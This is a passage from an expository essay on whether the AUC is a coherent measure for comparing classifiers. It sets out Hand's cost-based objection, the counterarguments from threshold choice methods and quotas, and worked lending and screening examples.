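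The problem arises when a lender uses the scores to make decisions about individual applicants. Applicants mostly come one at a time and the lender has to say yes or no to each, rather than pick out the repayer from a pair containing one repayer and one defaulter. How well the classifier does therefore depends on the threshold as well as on the order of the scores.

### Fixed error rates or fixed costs

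The AUC gives equal weight to every false positive rate, whatever the classifier. (In medical terms, it fixes the distribution of specificity, which is 1 minus the false positive rate.) One could therefore argue that the AUC is the fair measure, and that a measure with fixed costs is the one that changes from classifier to classifier.

Hand agrees that someone who fixes one has to let the other vary. To see why, write $x$ for the false positive rate and $R(x)$ for the true positive rate on the ROC curve. The misclassification loss is

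$$c\,\pi_0\,x + (1 - c)\,\pi_1\,(1 - R(x)),$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$R'(x) = \frac{c\,\pi_0}{(1 - c)\,\pi_1}.$$

The best operating point for a given $c$ is where the ROC curve has this slope. Two classifiers with differently shaped curves reach this slope at different false positive rates, so the same false positive rate is best at a different $c$ for each.

Suppose two classifiers, P and Q, are used on a population with equal class proportions. P has the ROC curve $R(x) = \sqrt{x}$, and Q has $R(x) = 2x - x^2$. The curves are mirror images, and the area under each is 2/3.

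| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Cost proportion for which a false positive rate of 0.25 is best | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Best false positive rate when $c$ = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Cost proportions covered when the false positive rate runs from 0 to 1 | 1/3 to 1 | 0 to 2/3 |
| Best policy when $c$ is below 1/3 | approve everyone | approve some |
| Best policy when $c$ is above 2/3 | approve some | refuse everyone |

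If the lender treats all false positive rates as equally likely, cost proportions below 1/3 get no weight in assessing P but a quarter of the weight in assessing Q. If the lender treats all values of $c$ as equally likely instead, the weights on the false positive rates differ between P and Q. With P, approving every applicant is the best policy for a third of the values of $c$, while with Q, refusing every applicant is best for a third of them.

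So the user has to choose, and Hand thinks that "cost should dominate specificity" because the relative cost of the errors is a feature of the problem, while the user decides the false positive rate. The 2010 paper describes this as a difference between belief and choice. A doctor can be right or wrong about how much worse it is to miss a disease than to raise a false alarm, but the false positive rate has no true value for the doctor to be right or wrong about.

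That paper supports this with two hypothetical diagnostic tests. Test T1 can detect 80% of the patients who have the disease with a false positive rate of 10%, or 85% with a false positive rate of 90%. Test T2 can also detect 80% with a false positive rate of 10%, but it can detect 95% with a false positive rate of 11%. A doctor who has decided in advance to detect 80% would rate the tests as equal, yet it would be perverse to stop at 80% with T2. If half of the patients have the disease, moving to the higher detection rate is worthwhile with T2 for anyone whose $c$ is below about 0.94, but with T1 only if $c$ is below about 0.06. A doctor whose $c$ is between these values would therefore choose a different detection rate for each test, even though the doctor's view of the costs is the same.

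This seems convincing for a user who is free to set the threshold. Not everyone is. Hand's own exception is a clinic that can treat only a given number of patients, where the resources fix the rate and $c$ is irrelevant. There the rate is as much a feature of the problem as any cost, and the argument for putting costs first lapses. (Screening of this kind is also where the AUC has its best defence.)

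Hand's argument holds even if, as another objection says, he treats costs as facts when they depend on value judgements. He concedes that researchers may hold different cost distributions. His argument requires only that each person's distribution stay the same when that person evaluates a different classifier, and a distribution based on value judgements can meet that condition.

*Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015) rejects the distributional assumptions in the H-measure, Hand's alternative to the AUC, as arbitrary, and notes that defenders of the AUC object to imposing a guessed cost distribution. Hand admits that his default distribution is partly arbitrary, and a poor guess could favour the wrong classifier for a particular user. But a user who declines to guess and compares AUCs as losses still gets a cost distribution for each classifier, derived from that classifier's scores.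 These objections are a good reason to think hard about which distribution to fix, but they don't refute any of the four premises.

### The same fault without any costs

It might look as if the problem arises only because Hand brings costs into it. The 2013 paper was written to rule this out. It supposes that the scores are calibrated, so that a threshold is a probability, and measures a classifier by the share of cases it gets right. At threshold $t$ that share is

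$$\pi_0 F_0(t) + \pi_1 (1 - F_1(t)).$$

Now average over thresholds drawn from the classifier's own score distribution, $\pi_0 f_0(t) + \pi_1 f_1(t)$. The result is

$$\frac{\pi_0^2}{2} + \frac{\pi_1^2}{2} + 2\,\pi_0 \pi_1\,\text{AUC}.$$

We can see this without integrals by drawing two cases at random, using the score of the first as the threshold, and classifying the second. Both cases belong to class 0 with probability $\pi_0^2$ and to class 1 with probability $\pi_1^2$, and in either event the second is classified correctly half the time. The cases come from different classes with probability $2\pi_0\pi_1$, and the classification is then correct when the class 1 case has the higher score, which happens with probability AUC.

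With equal class proportions, X's AUC of 0.80 gives an average accuracy of 0.65, and Y's AUC of 0.79 gives 0.645. These averages don't involve costs, but they are still taken over different thresholds. X's average uses a threshold of 0.8 half the time, while Y's never uses one above 0.704.

A lender's decision about an applicant should depend on the applicant's estimated probability of repaying, not on the method that estimated it. Suppose a lender approves applicants who have at least a 90% chance of repaying. The applicants who score 0.9 on a calibrated logistic regression and those who score 0.9 on a calibrated random forest may be different people, but about 90% of each group will repay, so both present the same risk to the lender. Hand and Anagnostopoulos argue that it would be irrational to be very likely to use a threshold of 0.9 with one classifier and very unlikely to use it with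 the other.

Averaging over thresholds may not avoid costs. On a calibrated scale the best threshold for $c$ is $c$, so a distribution over thresholds looks a lot like a cost distribution. The share of correct decisions is also an odd thing to average over thresholds, since someone who cared only about that share would always use a threshold of 0.5. But the paper's result also holds for any other measure that is linear in $F_0$ and $F_1$, averaged over any fixed mix of $f_0$ and $f_1$. In the simplest case, the share of class 0 that the classifier gets right, averaged over thresholds drawn from the class 1 scores, is the AUC itself.

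So the cost-free version drops the assumption that the user minimises a loss, but still assumes that the user sets the threshold as a probability. A clinic that investigates the top 5% of patients sets the threshold as a rank, and the probability at that rank can legitimately differ between classifiers.

### How the argument came together

Before Hand's 2009 paper, Hilden (1991) had already called the AUC an inconsistent criterion in *The Area under the ROC Curve and Its Competitors*, because diagnostic tests with indistinguishable clinical impacts may have different areas. For example, pooling model A's scores for the ten loan applicants by isotonic regression raises the area from 0.80 to 0.88 but leaves the minimum loss unchanged at every $c$, so a lender who sets the best threshold gains nothing. Hilden proposed that users first agree on a measure of regret about diagnostic uncertainty,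 then derive from it a single performance measure that anyone can calculate from the ROC curve. This puts every test on one agreed scale, as Hand later wanted. But Hilden's stated objection is that the area fails to track clinical impact, while Hand's is that it implies different costs for each test.

In *Comparing classifiers when the misallocation costs are uncertain*, Adams and Hand (1999) objected that the AUC covers every possible cost ratio, when in practice people nearly always know something about the ratio. Experts at a UK bank, for instance, told them that misclassifying a bad risk was 5 to 10 times as serious as misclassifying a good one, and most likely 9 times. Adams and Hand turned such answers into a triangular distribution over costs and used it to work out how confident one could be that one classifier would have a lower loss than another. They used the same distribution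 for both classifiers, as Hand would require in 2009. But they had not yet linked scores to costs, so they criticised the AUC for using too wide a range of costs without noticing that the range and the weights depend on the classifier.

Adams and Hand (1999) thought it meaningless to combine losses at different cost pairs, so they did not calculate an expected loss and only counted which classifier was ahead at each cost. This is in tension with Hand's 2009 argument, which depends on averaging losses over $c$. Hand's later set-up partly answers the objection, because it starts from a joint distribution of $c$ and the sum of the two costs. Losses can be averaged in dollars if both costs can be put in dollars, but if only the ratio of the costs is known, the average depends on how they are scaled, so the 1999 objection still has some force.

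The equation at the centre of the cost-free argument appeared in 2001, before the 2013 paper. Hand and Till averaged the proportion of correct classifications over thresholds drawn from the classifier's score distribution and obtained the formula above. They offered it as further insight into what the AUC measures and did not use it to object to the AUC.

In *Good practice in retail credit scorecard assessment*, Hand (2004, published in a journal in 2005) showed that for a population with shares $\pi_G$ and $\pi_B$ of good and bad customers, the average cost under the same weighting is $\pi_G \pi_B (1 - \text{Gini})$. This is the identity $L = 2\pi_0\pi_1(1 - \text{AUC})$ written in terms of the Gini coefficient. He called the weighting artificial because costs come from the consequences of actions and need not be related to the scores. He suggested instead asking the user for the lowest,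 highest and most likely thresholds and fitting a triangular weighting to them.

He was still criticising the weighting for being unrealistic and had not yet considered comparisons between scorecards. A triangular weighting over scores from 550 to 650 can cover one range of repayment chances on one scorecard and a different range on another. The repair would have worked if he had required calibrated scores, because a given threshold would then correspond to the same chance of repayment on every scorecard.

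In 2009 Hand connected these ideas by translating the weighting of thresholds into a weighting of costs, and wrote that nobody appeared to have recognised the problem before. The 2010 paper presented the argument to medical statisticians and added the distinction between belief and choice. By 2013 someone had pointed him to Hilden's work, which he and Anagnostopoulos then described as closely related.

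The 2013 paper estimated that more than 6,000 papers a year used the AUC to assess classifiers. Some researchers now warn of the problem even as they use the AUC. *Calibrating multiplex serology for Helicobacter pylori*, on blood tests for a stomach bacterium, cautions that the AUC treats misclassification costs incoherently across classifiers.

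## Is the AUC sound if thresholds are set in another way?

Hand's identity assumes that the user picks the threshold with the lowest loss for every cost proportion $c$. Flach and colleagues accept the algebra but call this assumption overly optimistic. Many people who use classifiers don't know about ROC curves, and even an expert who picks the best threshold on one sample may find that another would have been better on new cases. Their 2011 paper drops the assumption, and the AUC then becomes a linear function of a different average loss, whose weights are the same for every classifier.

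### A threshold taken from a random case

Flach and colleagues draw the costs and the threshold separately at random. The cost proportion $c$ is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and the threshold is the score of a case picked at random from the population. A lender following this rule would pick an application at random and approve everyone who scores higher.

Their loss scale differs from Hand's by a factor of 2. They let the costs of the two errors add up to 2 instead of 1, so the loss at threshold $t$ is

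$$2\,\big\{c\,\pi_0\,(1 - F_0(t)) + (1 - c)\,\pi_1\,F_1(t)\big\}.$$

Since the threshold doesn't depend on $c$, one can average over $c$ first. Both $c$ and $1 - c$ average 1/2, which cancels the 2 and leaves

$$\pi_0\,(1 - F_0(t)) + \pi_1\,F_1(t),$$

the error rate at $t$. The next step is to average this over thresholds drawn from the score distribution. Hand and Anagnostopoulos did the same with accuracy in their 2013 argument without costs, and subtracting their average accuracy from 1 gives the expected loss,

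$$2\,\pi_0\pi_1\,(1 - \text{AUC}) + \frac{\pi_0^2 + \pi_1^2}{2}.$$

The second term is the same for every classifier tested on the same population, so the classifier with the higher AUC has the lower loss. The weights are also the same for every classifier, because $c$ is uniform and each case's score is equally likely to be the threshold. Flach and colleagues conclude that Hand's objection no longer applies.

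They give another version in which the cost parameter includes the class proportions. It replaces $c$ by the skew,

$$z = \frac{c\,\pi_0}{c\,\pi_0 + (1 - c)\,\pi_1},$$

which rises when false positives become more expensive and also when class 0 becomes more common. If $z$ is uniform and the threshold comes from a random case in a balanced population, the expected loss is $(1 - \text{AUC})/2 + 1/4$. It runs from 1/4 for a classifier that ranks every class 1 case above every class 0 case to 3/4 for one that ranks them all the wrong way round. The perfect ranker still loses 1/4 because the threshold can fall anywhere in its ranking, and only a threshold exactly between the two classes avoids errors. The worst ranker does better than 1 because a threshold near either end of its ranking puts almost everyone in one class, and half of those assignments are right.

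The ten loan applicants ranked by Model A, with its AUC of 0.80, give a check by hand. A lender can cut the ranking in eleven places, from approving no one to approving everyone. Going down the list, these cuts produce 5, 4, 5, 4, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4 and 5 errors. That makes 40 errors in 110 decisions, or a loss of 0.364. Flach and colleagues' formula for a test set of $n$ cases,

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\cdot\frac{1 - \text{AUC}}{2} + \frac{n+2}{n+1}\cdot\frac{1}{4},$$

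gives the same number.

Apart from the subtraction from 1, this is the average that Hand and Anagnostopoulos used to argue against the AUC. Flach and colleagues interpret it as an average over random positions in the ranking, which mean the same thing for every classifier, whereas Hand and Anagnostopoulos interpret it as an average over random probability thresholds, whose distribution changes with the classifier.

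### What happens to the costs

Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012), in *A Unified View of Performance Metrics*, extended the result after a suggestion from Hand himself. The cost proportion need not be uniform. If it has any distribution with mean $\bar c$, the expected loss is

$$2\,\pi_0\pi_1\,(1 - \text{AUC}) + \pi_0^2\,\bar c + \pi_1^2\,(1 - \bar c).$$

Beliefs about costs affect only the constant, so someone who thinks bad loans are ruinous would rank classifiers in the same order as someone who thinks they hardly matter. This result is stronger than the original, but it holds because the user ignores costs when setting the threshold.

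In their 2021 notes, Hand and Anagnostopoulos agree that the interpretation is coherent but ask why anyone would set thresholds this way. If the threshold is independent of $c$, the expected loss is the same as if every false positive cost $\bar c$ and every false negative cost $1 - \bar c$. A problem with known costs has a best threshold, so the user should always use that threshold instead of drawing one at random.

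Classifier X sorts applicants into a high-scoring half, of whom 80% repay, and a low-scoring half, of whom 20% repay. A lender who knows nothing about $c$ can always approve only the high-scoring half and will be wrong about 20% of applicants, for an expected loss of 0.20 on Flach and colleagues' scale. If the lender instead uses a random applicant's score as the threshold, half of the draws lead to approving everyone or no one, and the expected loss rises to 0.35.

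Hernández-Orallo and colleagues say that users will hardly ever lack all information about costs, and suggest that the random threshold could be used for a worst-case estimate. Their main defence of the AUC rests on a different rule for setting the threshold, which does use the costs.

### Each rule has its own measure

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call any rule that turns a cost proportion into a threshold a threshold choice method. The same scores can produce very different losses under different rules, so a model has no expected loss until someone specifies both a cost distribution and a rule. They keep the cost distribution uniform and vary the rule. On the doubled loss scale, the results are:

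| Threshold choice method | What the user does | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Uses the same threshold for every $c$ | Error rate at that threshold |
| Score-uniform | Draws a threshold evenly from 0 to 1 | Mean absolute error of the scores |
| Score-driven | Sets the threshold equal to $c$ | Brier score |
| Rate-uniform | Assigns a random share of cases to class 0, with every share equally likely | $\pi_0\pi_1(1 - 2\,\text{AUC}) + 1/2$ |
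| Rate-driven | Assigns a share $c$ of cases to class 0 | $\pi_0\pi_1(1 - 2\,\text{AUC}) + 1/3$ |
| Optimal | Uses the threshold with the lowest loss at $c$ | Brier score after the best possible recalibration |

The rate-uniform rule is Flach and colleagues' random case under another name, since a random case has a random position in the ranking.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for class 1 and 0 for class 0. Under the score-driven rule, a lender who sets the threshold at $c$ approves a defaulter with a score of $s$ whenever $c$ is below $s$, and each such mistake costs $2c$. Averaged over a uniform $c$, the cost is $\int_0^s 2c\,dc = s^2$. By the same reasoning, a repayer with a score of $s$ costs $(1 - s)^2$ on average. These are the squared errors that the Brier score averages, so it equals the average cost under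 this rule.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues illustrate the framework by testing a naive Bayes classifier (a probability model that treats the features as independent within each class) and a decision tree on the same dataset. The last four rows are expected losses, so lower is better.

| | Naive Bayes | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.791 | 0.671 |
| Brier score | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| Loss with the threshold fixed at 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
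| Loss, score-driven | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| Loss, rate-driven | 0.188 | 0.248 |
| Loss, optimal | 0.095 | 0.209 |

Naive Bayes orders the cases better than the decision tree, but its scores are poor probabilities. A user who treats them as probabilities and sets the threshold at 0.5 gets 51% of cases wrong, which is worse than tossing a coin. The tree is better for anyone who trusts the scores, though naive Bayes is better if only the order is used. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues recommend naive Bayes with the rate-driven rule, which has a lower loss than the tree has under any of these rules.

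The optimal rule does better still. For naive Bayes its loss is 0.095, about half the rate-driven rule's 0.188. They regard this as an optimistic limit, because the thresholds are chosen on the same cases used to measure the loss. Someone choosing thresholds from a small validation sample could do much worse, and isotonic regression, the recalibration method that corresponds to the optimal rule, is known to overfit when data are scarce. The AUC's defenders therefore have a point wherever the scores are untrustworthy and there are too few labelled cases to fix them. But the gap is large, and with a big enough validation sample most of the gain should remain.

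### The rate-driven rule

The rate-driven rule is the defenders' best example of a sensible way to set thresholds that makes the user's loss depend on the AUC. A lender following it refuses 10% of applicants if $c$ = 0.1 and 90% if $c$ = 0.9, so the lender makes fewer loans when bad loans cost more. The scores don't have to be probabilities, but the lender needs a batch of applicants to rank.

Its expected loss follows from the fact that the share refused is $\pi_0 F_0(t) + \pi_1 F_1(t)$. If the lender sets this equal to $c$, the loss simplifies to

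$$2\,\big\{c\,(\pi_0 - c) + \pi_1 F_1(t)\big\}.$$

Averaging the first part over a uniform $c$ gives $\pi_0 - 2/3$. For the second part, refusing a uniformly distributed share is the same as drawing the threshold from the score distribution, so $F_1(t)$ averages $\pi_0(1 - \text{AUC}) + \pi_1/2$. Adding the parts gives $\pi_0\pi_1(1 - 2\,\text{AUC}) + 1/3$. For every classifier, this loss is exactly 1/6 lower than under the rate-uniform rule, and that difference is the gain from letting the costs influence the threshold.

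The rule is still a crude way to use the costs. With equal class proportions, even a perfect ranker has a loss of 1/12 under it. Suppose that $c$ = 0.8 and the classifier has ranked all the repayers above all the defaulters. The lender could approve the top half and lose nothing, but the rule refuses 80% of applicants, including three in five repayers. For a perfect ranker, the rule is right only when $c$ equals the share of defaulters, or when $c$ is 0 or 1 and one of the errors costs nothing.

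When the classifier is weak, the rate-driven rule can do worse than ignoring the scores. With equal class proportions, a lender who knows $c$ but has no classifier can approve everyone when $c$ is below 1/2 and no one when it is above, for an average loss of 0.25. The rate-driven loss is below 0.25 only if the AUC is above 2/3. The decision tree in the example, with an AUC of 0.671 and a loss of 0.248, is only slightly better than having no classifier.

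When one class is rare, the rule can choose a bad threshold even if the classifier ranks well. If 95% of applicants repay and $c$ = 0.9, approving everyone gives a loss of 0.09, while refusing 90% of applicants gives at least 0.17, because most of those refused would repay. The version with skews reduces the problem because it uses $z$, which is about 0.32 here, and calculates the share refused as if the classes were balanced.

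The same paper shows that if the scores are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, the rate-driven and score-driven rules choose the same threshold, because the share of cases scoring below $c$ is $c$. The Brier score is then a linear function of the AUC. Using the rate-driven rule therefore amounts to replacing each score by its rank and treating the rank as a probability. This is harmless for a classifier whose calibrated scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. With balanced classes, such a classifier has an AUC of 5/6, and its rate-driven loss of 0.167 is also its minimum loss.

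The rule increases the loss for a classifier with calibrated scores spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.6. A lender with $c$ = 0.7 should refuse everyone, since no applicant has more than a 60% chance of repaying, but the rule approves the top 30%. The average loss is 0.300, compared with 0.247 with the best thresholds. The cost distribution is now the same for both classifiers, as Hand requires, but the penalty comes from poorly chosen thresholds instead.

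At the end of their paper, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues recommend the AUC only in some cases. They recommend accuracy if the threshold is fixed, and the Brier score if the scores are reliable probabilities. If the scores are unreliable but the ROC curve is good enough for choosing thresholds, they recommend the loss under the optimal rule. They recommend the AUC for users who will know the costs when they apply the model but can trust neither its scores nor its ROC curve, and consider it an option for users who will never know the costs.

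### Filling a quota

Some users set thresholds by rank. A bank may have enough staff to investigate only 500 card transactions a day, and a hospital may have a limited number of scanner appointments. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013) treat this as a separate problem, in which the AUC is coherent.

Suppose a bank has only enough staff to investigate a limited number of transactions, and two classifiers each give the same transaction a 0.91 chance of being fraudulent. The bank might investigate it under one classifier and ignore it under the other, because the second gives more transactions a higher chance. Treating equal risks differently would be irrational in ordinary classification, but it is sensible here because the limit on staff makes the decision about one transaction depend on the scores of all the others.

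If the bank knows its quota, it can count how many frauds each classifier finds within it. A summary over many thresholds is useful only if the bank knows there will be a quota but not how large it will be. The bank then needs a distribution over possible quotas, which depends on what it believes about its future resources and not on the classifiers. If every quota from 0% to 100% is equally likely, the expected number of frauds found is a linear function of the AUC.

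Baranovski puts this in a form without costs or class proportions. The Youden index of a threshold is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate,

$$J(t) = F_0(t) - F_1(t).$$

The Youden index is zero for someone who picks cases at random and 1 for someone who acts on all of class 1 and none of class 0. Baranovski's theorem is that the AUC equals 1/2 plus the average Youden index over all shares acted on. To prove this for continuous scores, let the share be uniformly distributed. The threshold then has the same distribution as the scores of all cases, so the average of $F_0$ is $\pi_0/2 + \pi_1\,\text{AUC}$ and the average of $F_1$ is $\pi_0(1 - \text{AUC}) + \pi_1/2$. The average Youden index is their difference, $\text{AUC} - 1/2$.

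For Model A, the Youden index after approving the top 1, 2, ..., 9 applicants is 0.2, 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Approving all ten gives 0. These ten values average 0.30, and adding 0.5 gives the AUC, 0.80.

The identity makes it easy to see how both sides can be right about the weights. The two classifiers with evenly spread calibrated scores, one from 0 to 1 and the other from 0.4 to 0.6, reach the same share of applicants at different thresholds:

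| Share approved | Threshold, scores from 0 to 1 | Threshold, scores from 0.4 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.42 |

The AUC gives each row the same weight for both classifiers, so it compares them on equal terms for a bank with a quota, which cares about the rows. A lender with a fixed view of costs cares about the thresholds, because the best threshold on a calibrated scale is the cost proportion $c$. For this lender, the AUC spreads its weight over every cost proportion for one classifier but puts it all between 0.4 and 0.6 for the other. Baranovski likewise says that the AUC weights every model alike as a ranking measure, but not as an average over cost thresholds.

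### Are all quotas equally likely?

Hand and Anagnostopoulos accept that the AUC is coherent for users with quotas, but they think it is still the wrong measure for nearly all of them. Weighting all shares equally means assuming that a clinic is as likely to call back almost everyone as almost no one. Their 2021 notes give the example of Stoneman syndrome, which affects about one person in two million. A doctor screening for it may not know how many people the clinic can examine, but does know that it won't be 90% of the population.

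Hand and Anagnostopoulos argue that a uniform distribution over the quota is a strong assumption, not just an expression of ignorance, and that people who report the AUC make it without realising. It seems reasonable for someone who knows only that the quota lies between 0% and 100% to start with a uniform distribution, but it is hard to find a real clinic or bank that knows so little.

*ROC Curves in Cost Space* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2013), which defends the AUC, concedes that in screening it is "almost never the case" that the whole range of inspection rates matters, because budgets set a minimum and a maximum. It proposes measuring performance only between those limits and gives an example in which this changes the choice of model.

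A firm has two models that rank the same ten customers, seven of whom would respond to a mailing. The first model has an AUC of 13/21 (0.62) and the second has 11/21 (0.52). The firm's fixed costs make it pointless to write to fewer than 10% of customers, and its budget covers at most 50%. The first model ranks a non-responder third. The second ranks its first non-responder fourth and makes most of its mistakes further down. Between 10% and 50%, the loss due to bad ranking is 0.05 for the first model and 0.03 for the second, so the firm should use the model with the lower AUC.

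The example with ten invented customers only shows that such a reversal is possible. The paper also compares a decision tree with a nearest-neighbour model, which classifies a case by looking at similar past cases, on a standard dataset of German loan applicants. Under the rate-driven rule, the decision tree has the lower loss over the full range, 0.27 against 0.29. If the lender approves at most 35% of applicants, the nearest-neighbour model has the lower loss, 0.091 against 0.093. That difference is too small to matter much on one dataset, but the tree no longer has an advantage.

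Restricting the range doesn't necessarily solve Hand's problem. Statisticians have long used the partial AUC, the area under part of the ROC curve, and Hand and Anagnostopoulos note that it can be coherent or incoherent depending on how the user chooses the range and the thresholds within it. A budget sets the same limits for every classifier, but limits based on a range of calibrated scores would correspond to different shares for different classifiers, and averaging uniformly over those shares would bring back Hand's problem.

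### The AUC as a measure of ranking alone

A defender can also ignore thresholds and say that the AUC measures ranking. Hand accepts this reading. Flach and colleagues call it "undoubtedly model-independent", but they also argue that the AUC can be a coherent measure of classification, and they trace the apparent incoherence to Hand's restriction to optimal thresholds.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos reply that cases rarely arrive in pairs with one known to come from each class, though they allow for exceptions. An example would be a hearing experiment in which the subject hears two sounds and knows that exactly one contains the signal.

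A decision-maker can be indifferent to how a classifier orders many of the pairs that the AUC counts. Suppose that a clinic has 10,000 patients, of whom 100 are sick, and investigates the 500 with the highest scores, finding 60 of the sick. The 40 sick and 9,460 healthy patients who are not investigated form 378,400 pairs, or 38% of all the pairs of a sick and a healthy patient. If the classifier ranks the 40 missed patients just below the cutoff, it gets all of these pairs right, and if it ranks them last, it gets all of them wrong. The AUC differs by 0.38 between the two cases, although the clinic finds the same 60 sick patients in both.

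This counts against the AUC only if the clinic's capacity is fixed. If capacity might double next year, it matters a great deal whether the missed patients are just below the cutoff or at the bottom of the list. But then the clinic again has to consider which shares of patients it might act on and how likely each share is.

### Which user is the AUC for?

Both sides have their theorems right. They disagree about how people set thresholds, and this can change which classifier is better. Here are classifier X, with an AUC of 0.80, and classifier Y, with an AUC of 0.79, under the different rules, with uniform costs and the doubled loss scale:

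| Threshold choice method | Loss, X | Loss, Y | Lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of a random case | 0.350 | 0.355 | X |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.210 | X |
| Rate-driven | 0.183 | 0.188 | X |
| Score-driven | 0.160 | 0.148 | Y |
| Optimal | 0.160 | 0.148 | Y |

The AUC picks the right classifier for a lender who sets thresholds blindly or by share. It also happens to pick the right one for a lender with a fixed threshold, although the theorem supports using accuracy in that case. A lender who adjusts the threshold to the costs should buy Y. Since X and Y are calibrated, that lender can set the threshold to $c$ without a ROC curve or a search.

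The case for the AUC is weakest for users who set thresholds blindly, because they could lower their loss by choosing one threshold and keeping it. The case is much stronger for users with quotas, because there are many of them and Hand's objection about costs doesn't apply to them. But they usually know roughly how many cases they can handle, so a measure that covers only plausible quotas would suit them better than the AUC.

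Most of the argument then depends on users who have costs in mind and try to set the threshold accordingly. Flach and colleagues are right that such people will often miss the best threshold, but it doesn't follow that the AUC reflects their losses. If a classifier's scores are calibrated and spread evenly from 0 to 1, its average loss is 0.167 when the lender always finds the best threshold. A lender who is always off by 0.1, for example approving at 0.8 when the threshold should be 0.7, loses at most 0.01 more. A lender who uses the score of a random applicant as the threshold loses 0.333, twice the minimum. People who tune their thresholds imperfectly are therefore much closer to Hand's ideal user than to the one in Flach and colleagues' theorem, and his objection to comparing classifiers by AUC applies to them almost fully.

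## Can the AUC prefer the worse classifier?

Using different costs for each classifier doesn't always lead to the wrong choice. If one ROC curve lies on or above another at every false positive rate, the AUC cannot rank the worse classifier higher, whatever the user's costs.

To prove this, fix a cost proportion $c$, and let $x$ be the false positive rate at which the lower classifier reaches its minimum loss. The upper classifier can operate at the same $x$, if necessary by choosing at random between two thresholds. Its true positive rate there is at least as high, so its loss there, and therefore its minimum loss, is no greater than the lower classifier's minimum. This holds at every $c$, so the upper classifier's average minimum loss is also no greater under any cost distribution that is the same for both classifiers. Its AUC is also at least as high, because its curve has at least as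 much area under it.

When one ROC curve dominates another, performance measures are guaranteed to rank the classifiers in the same order only if the thresholds are well chosen. Hand's 2010 claim that all measures agree in this case is therefore too strong. Someone who trusts badly calibrated scores and sets the threshold at 0.5 can lose more with the classifier that has the higher curve. The AUC can also rank one classifier above another that is equally good. If two curves differ only below their shared convex hull, the classifiers have the same minimum loss at every $c$. Hilden raised this objection in 1991.

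A reversal can therefore happen only if the curves cross, but the implied costs can differ even when the curves don't cross. Classifier X puts 40 of 50 repayers and 10 of 50 defaulters in its high-scoring half. Suppose a weaker classifier, Z, puts 35 repayers and 15 defaulters there. X's curve is never below Z's, and X has the higher AUC, 0.80 against 0.70. The implied costs are $c$ = 0.2 and 0.8 for X, and 0.3 and 0.7 for Z.

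The AUCs put the classifiers in the right order, but the size of the gap is misleading. They correspond to average losses of 0.100 and 0.150, a difference of 0.050. If the lender's costs are the ones implied by X, the difference is zero, because at those costs neither classifier does better than treating all applicants alike. With uniform costs, the difference is 0.025.

### Three curves with the same hull

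Hand's 2009 paper compares three artificial ROC curves. H, his alternative to the AUC, is the fractional reduction in expected minimum loss under the same cost distribution for every classifier. In this comparison, that distribution peaks at equal costs.

| | First curve | Second curve | Third curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| AUCH (area under the convex hull) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
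| H | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.286 |

By AUC, the first classifier is no better than a coin toss. By H, it is the best of the three.

A classifier with the first column's values is easy to build. Suppose half of all applicants repay, and the classifier ranks half of the repayers at the top, then all the defaulters, then the other repayers. The ROC curve rises to a true positive rate of 0.5, runs flat to the right-hand edge and then rises to the top-right corner. The area under it is 0.5, yet a lender could approve the top quarter of applicants without any defaults.

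The flat stretch is a dent that accounts for the whole 0.25 gap in AUC between the first curve and the others. A lender who sets the best thresholds never places one partway through the defaulters, so the dent doesn't add to the lender's losses. Replacing each curve with its convex hull removes the dent and makes the areas under the three curves equal.

The remaining differences in H come from the weights. With equal classes, each of the three curves has an expected minimum loss of 0.125 under its own implied costs, so their areas are equal, but their losses differ when all three are evaluated under the same costs. The second and third curves are the pair mentioned earlier, whose implied weights on $c$ = 0.5 are about 0.7 and zero.

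A higher H doesn't make a classifier best for every lender. One classifier with the second column's values identifies about 15% of applicants as certain repayers and 15% as certain defaulters, and leaves the other 71% in a group where half repay. It reduces the minimum loss by 29% at every $c$. The first classifier halves the minimum loss when $c$ is above 0.5 but doesn't reduce it when $c$ is below 1/3. A lender should prefer the first if $c$ is above about 0.41 and the second otherwise. The second and third curves differ by only 0.007 in H, so even very different implied costs may have little effect on the comparison.

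### Bank customers and osteoporosis

Hand also found a reversal in real data, a small set of bank customers from a textbook on credit scoring. He fitted two logistic regressions to predict whether each customer would turn out good or bad. One used age, number of children, number of other dependants and whether the customer had a phone. The other used the value of the customer's home, the outstanding mortgage and various monthly outgoings.

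| Predictors | AUC | H |
|---|---|---|
| Personal details | 0.567 | 0.038 |
| Home and outgoings | 0.591 | 0.035 |

The second model has the higher AUC but the lower H. Neither is much use, since an H of 0.038 means the model reduces the expected loss by less than 4%.

Chance could easily produce gaps this small. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave a formula for the standard error of an AUC. For an area $A$ estimated from $n_1$ cases of class 1 and $n_0$ of class 0, it is

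$$\sqrt{\frac{A(1 - A) + (n_1 - 1)\left(\frac{A}{2 - A} - A^2\right) + (n_0 - 1)\left(\frac{2A^2}{1 + A} - A^2\right)}{n_1 n_0}}.$$

With 900 good customers and 300 bad ones, for instance, each of these AUCs would have a standard error of nearly 0.02. If the two estimates were independent, their difference would have a standard error of 0.026, more than the observed gap of 0.024. The models score the same customers, so the true standard error is probably somewhat smaller, but the AUC gap would still be weak evidence. There is no reason to put more trust in the 0.003 gap in H. The example shows that the two measures can disagree on real data, but not which model the bank should use.

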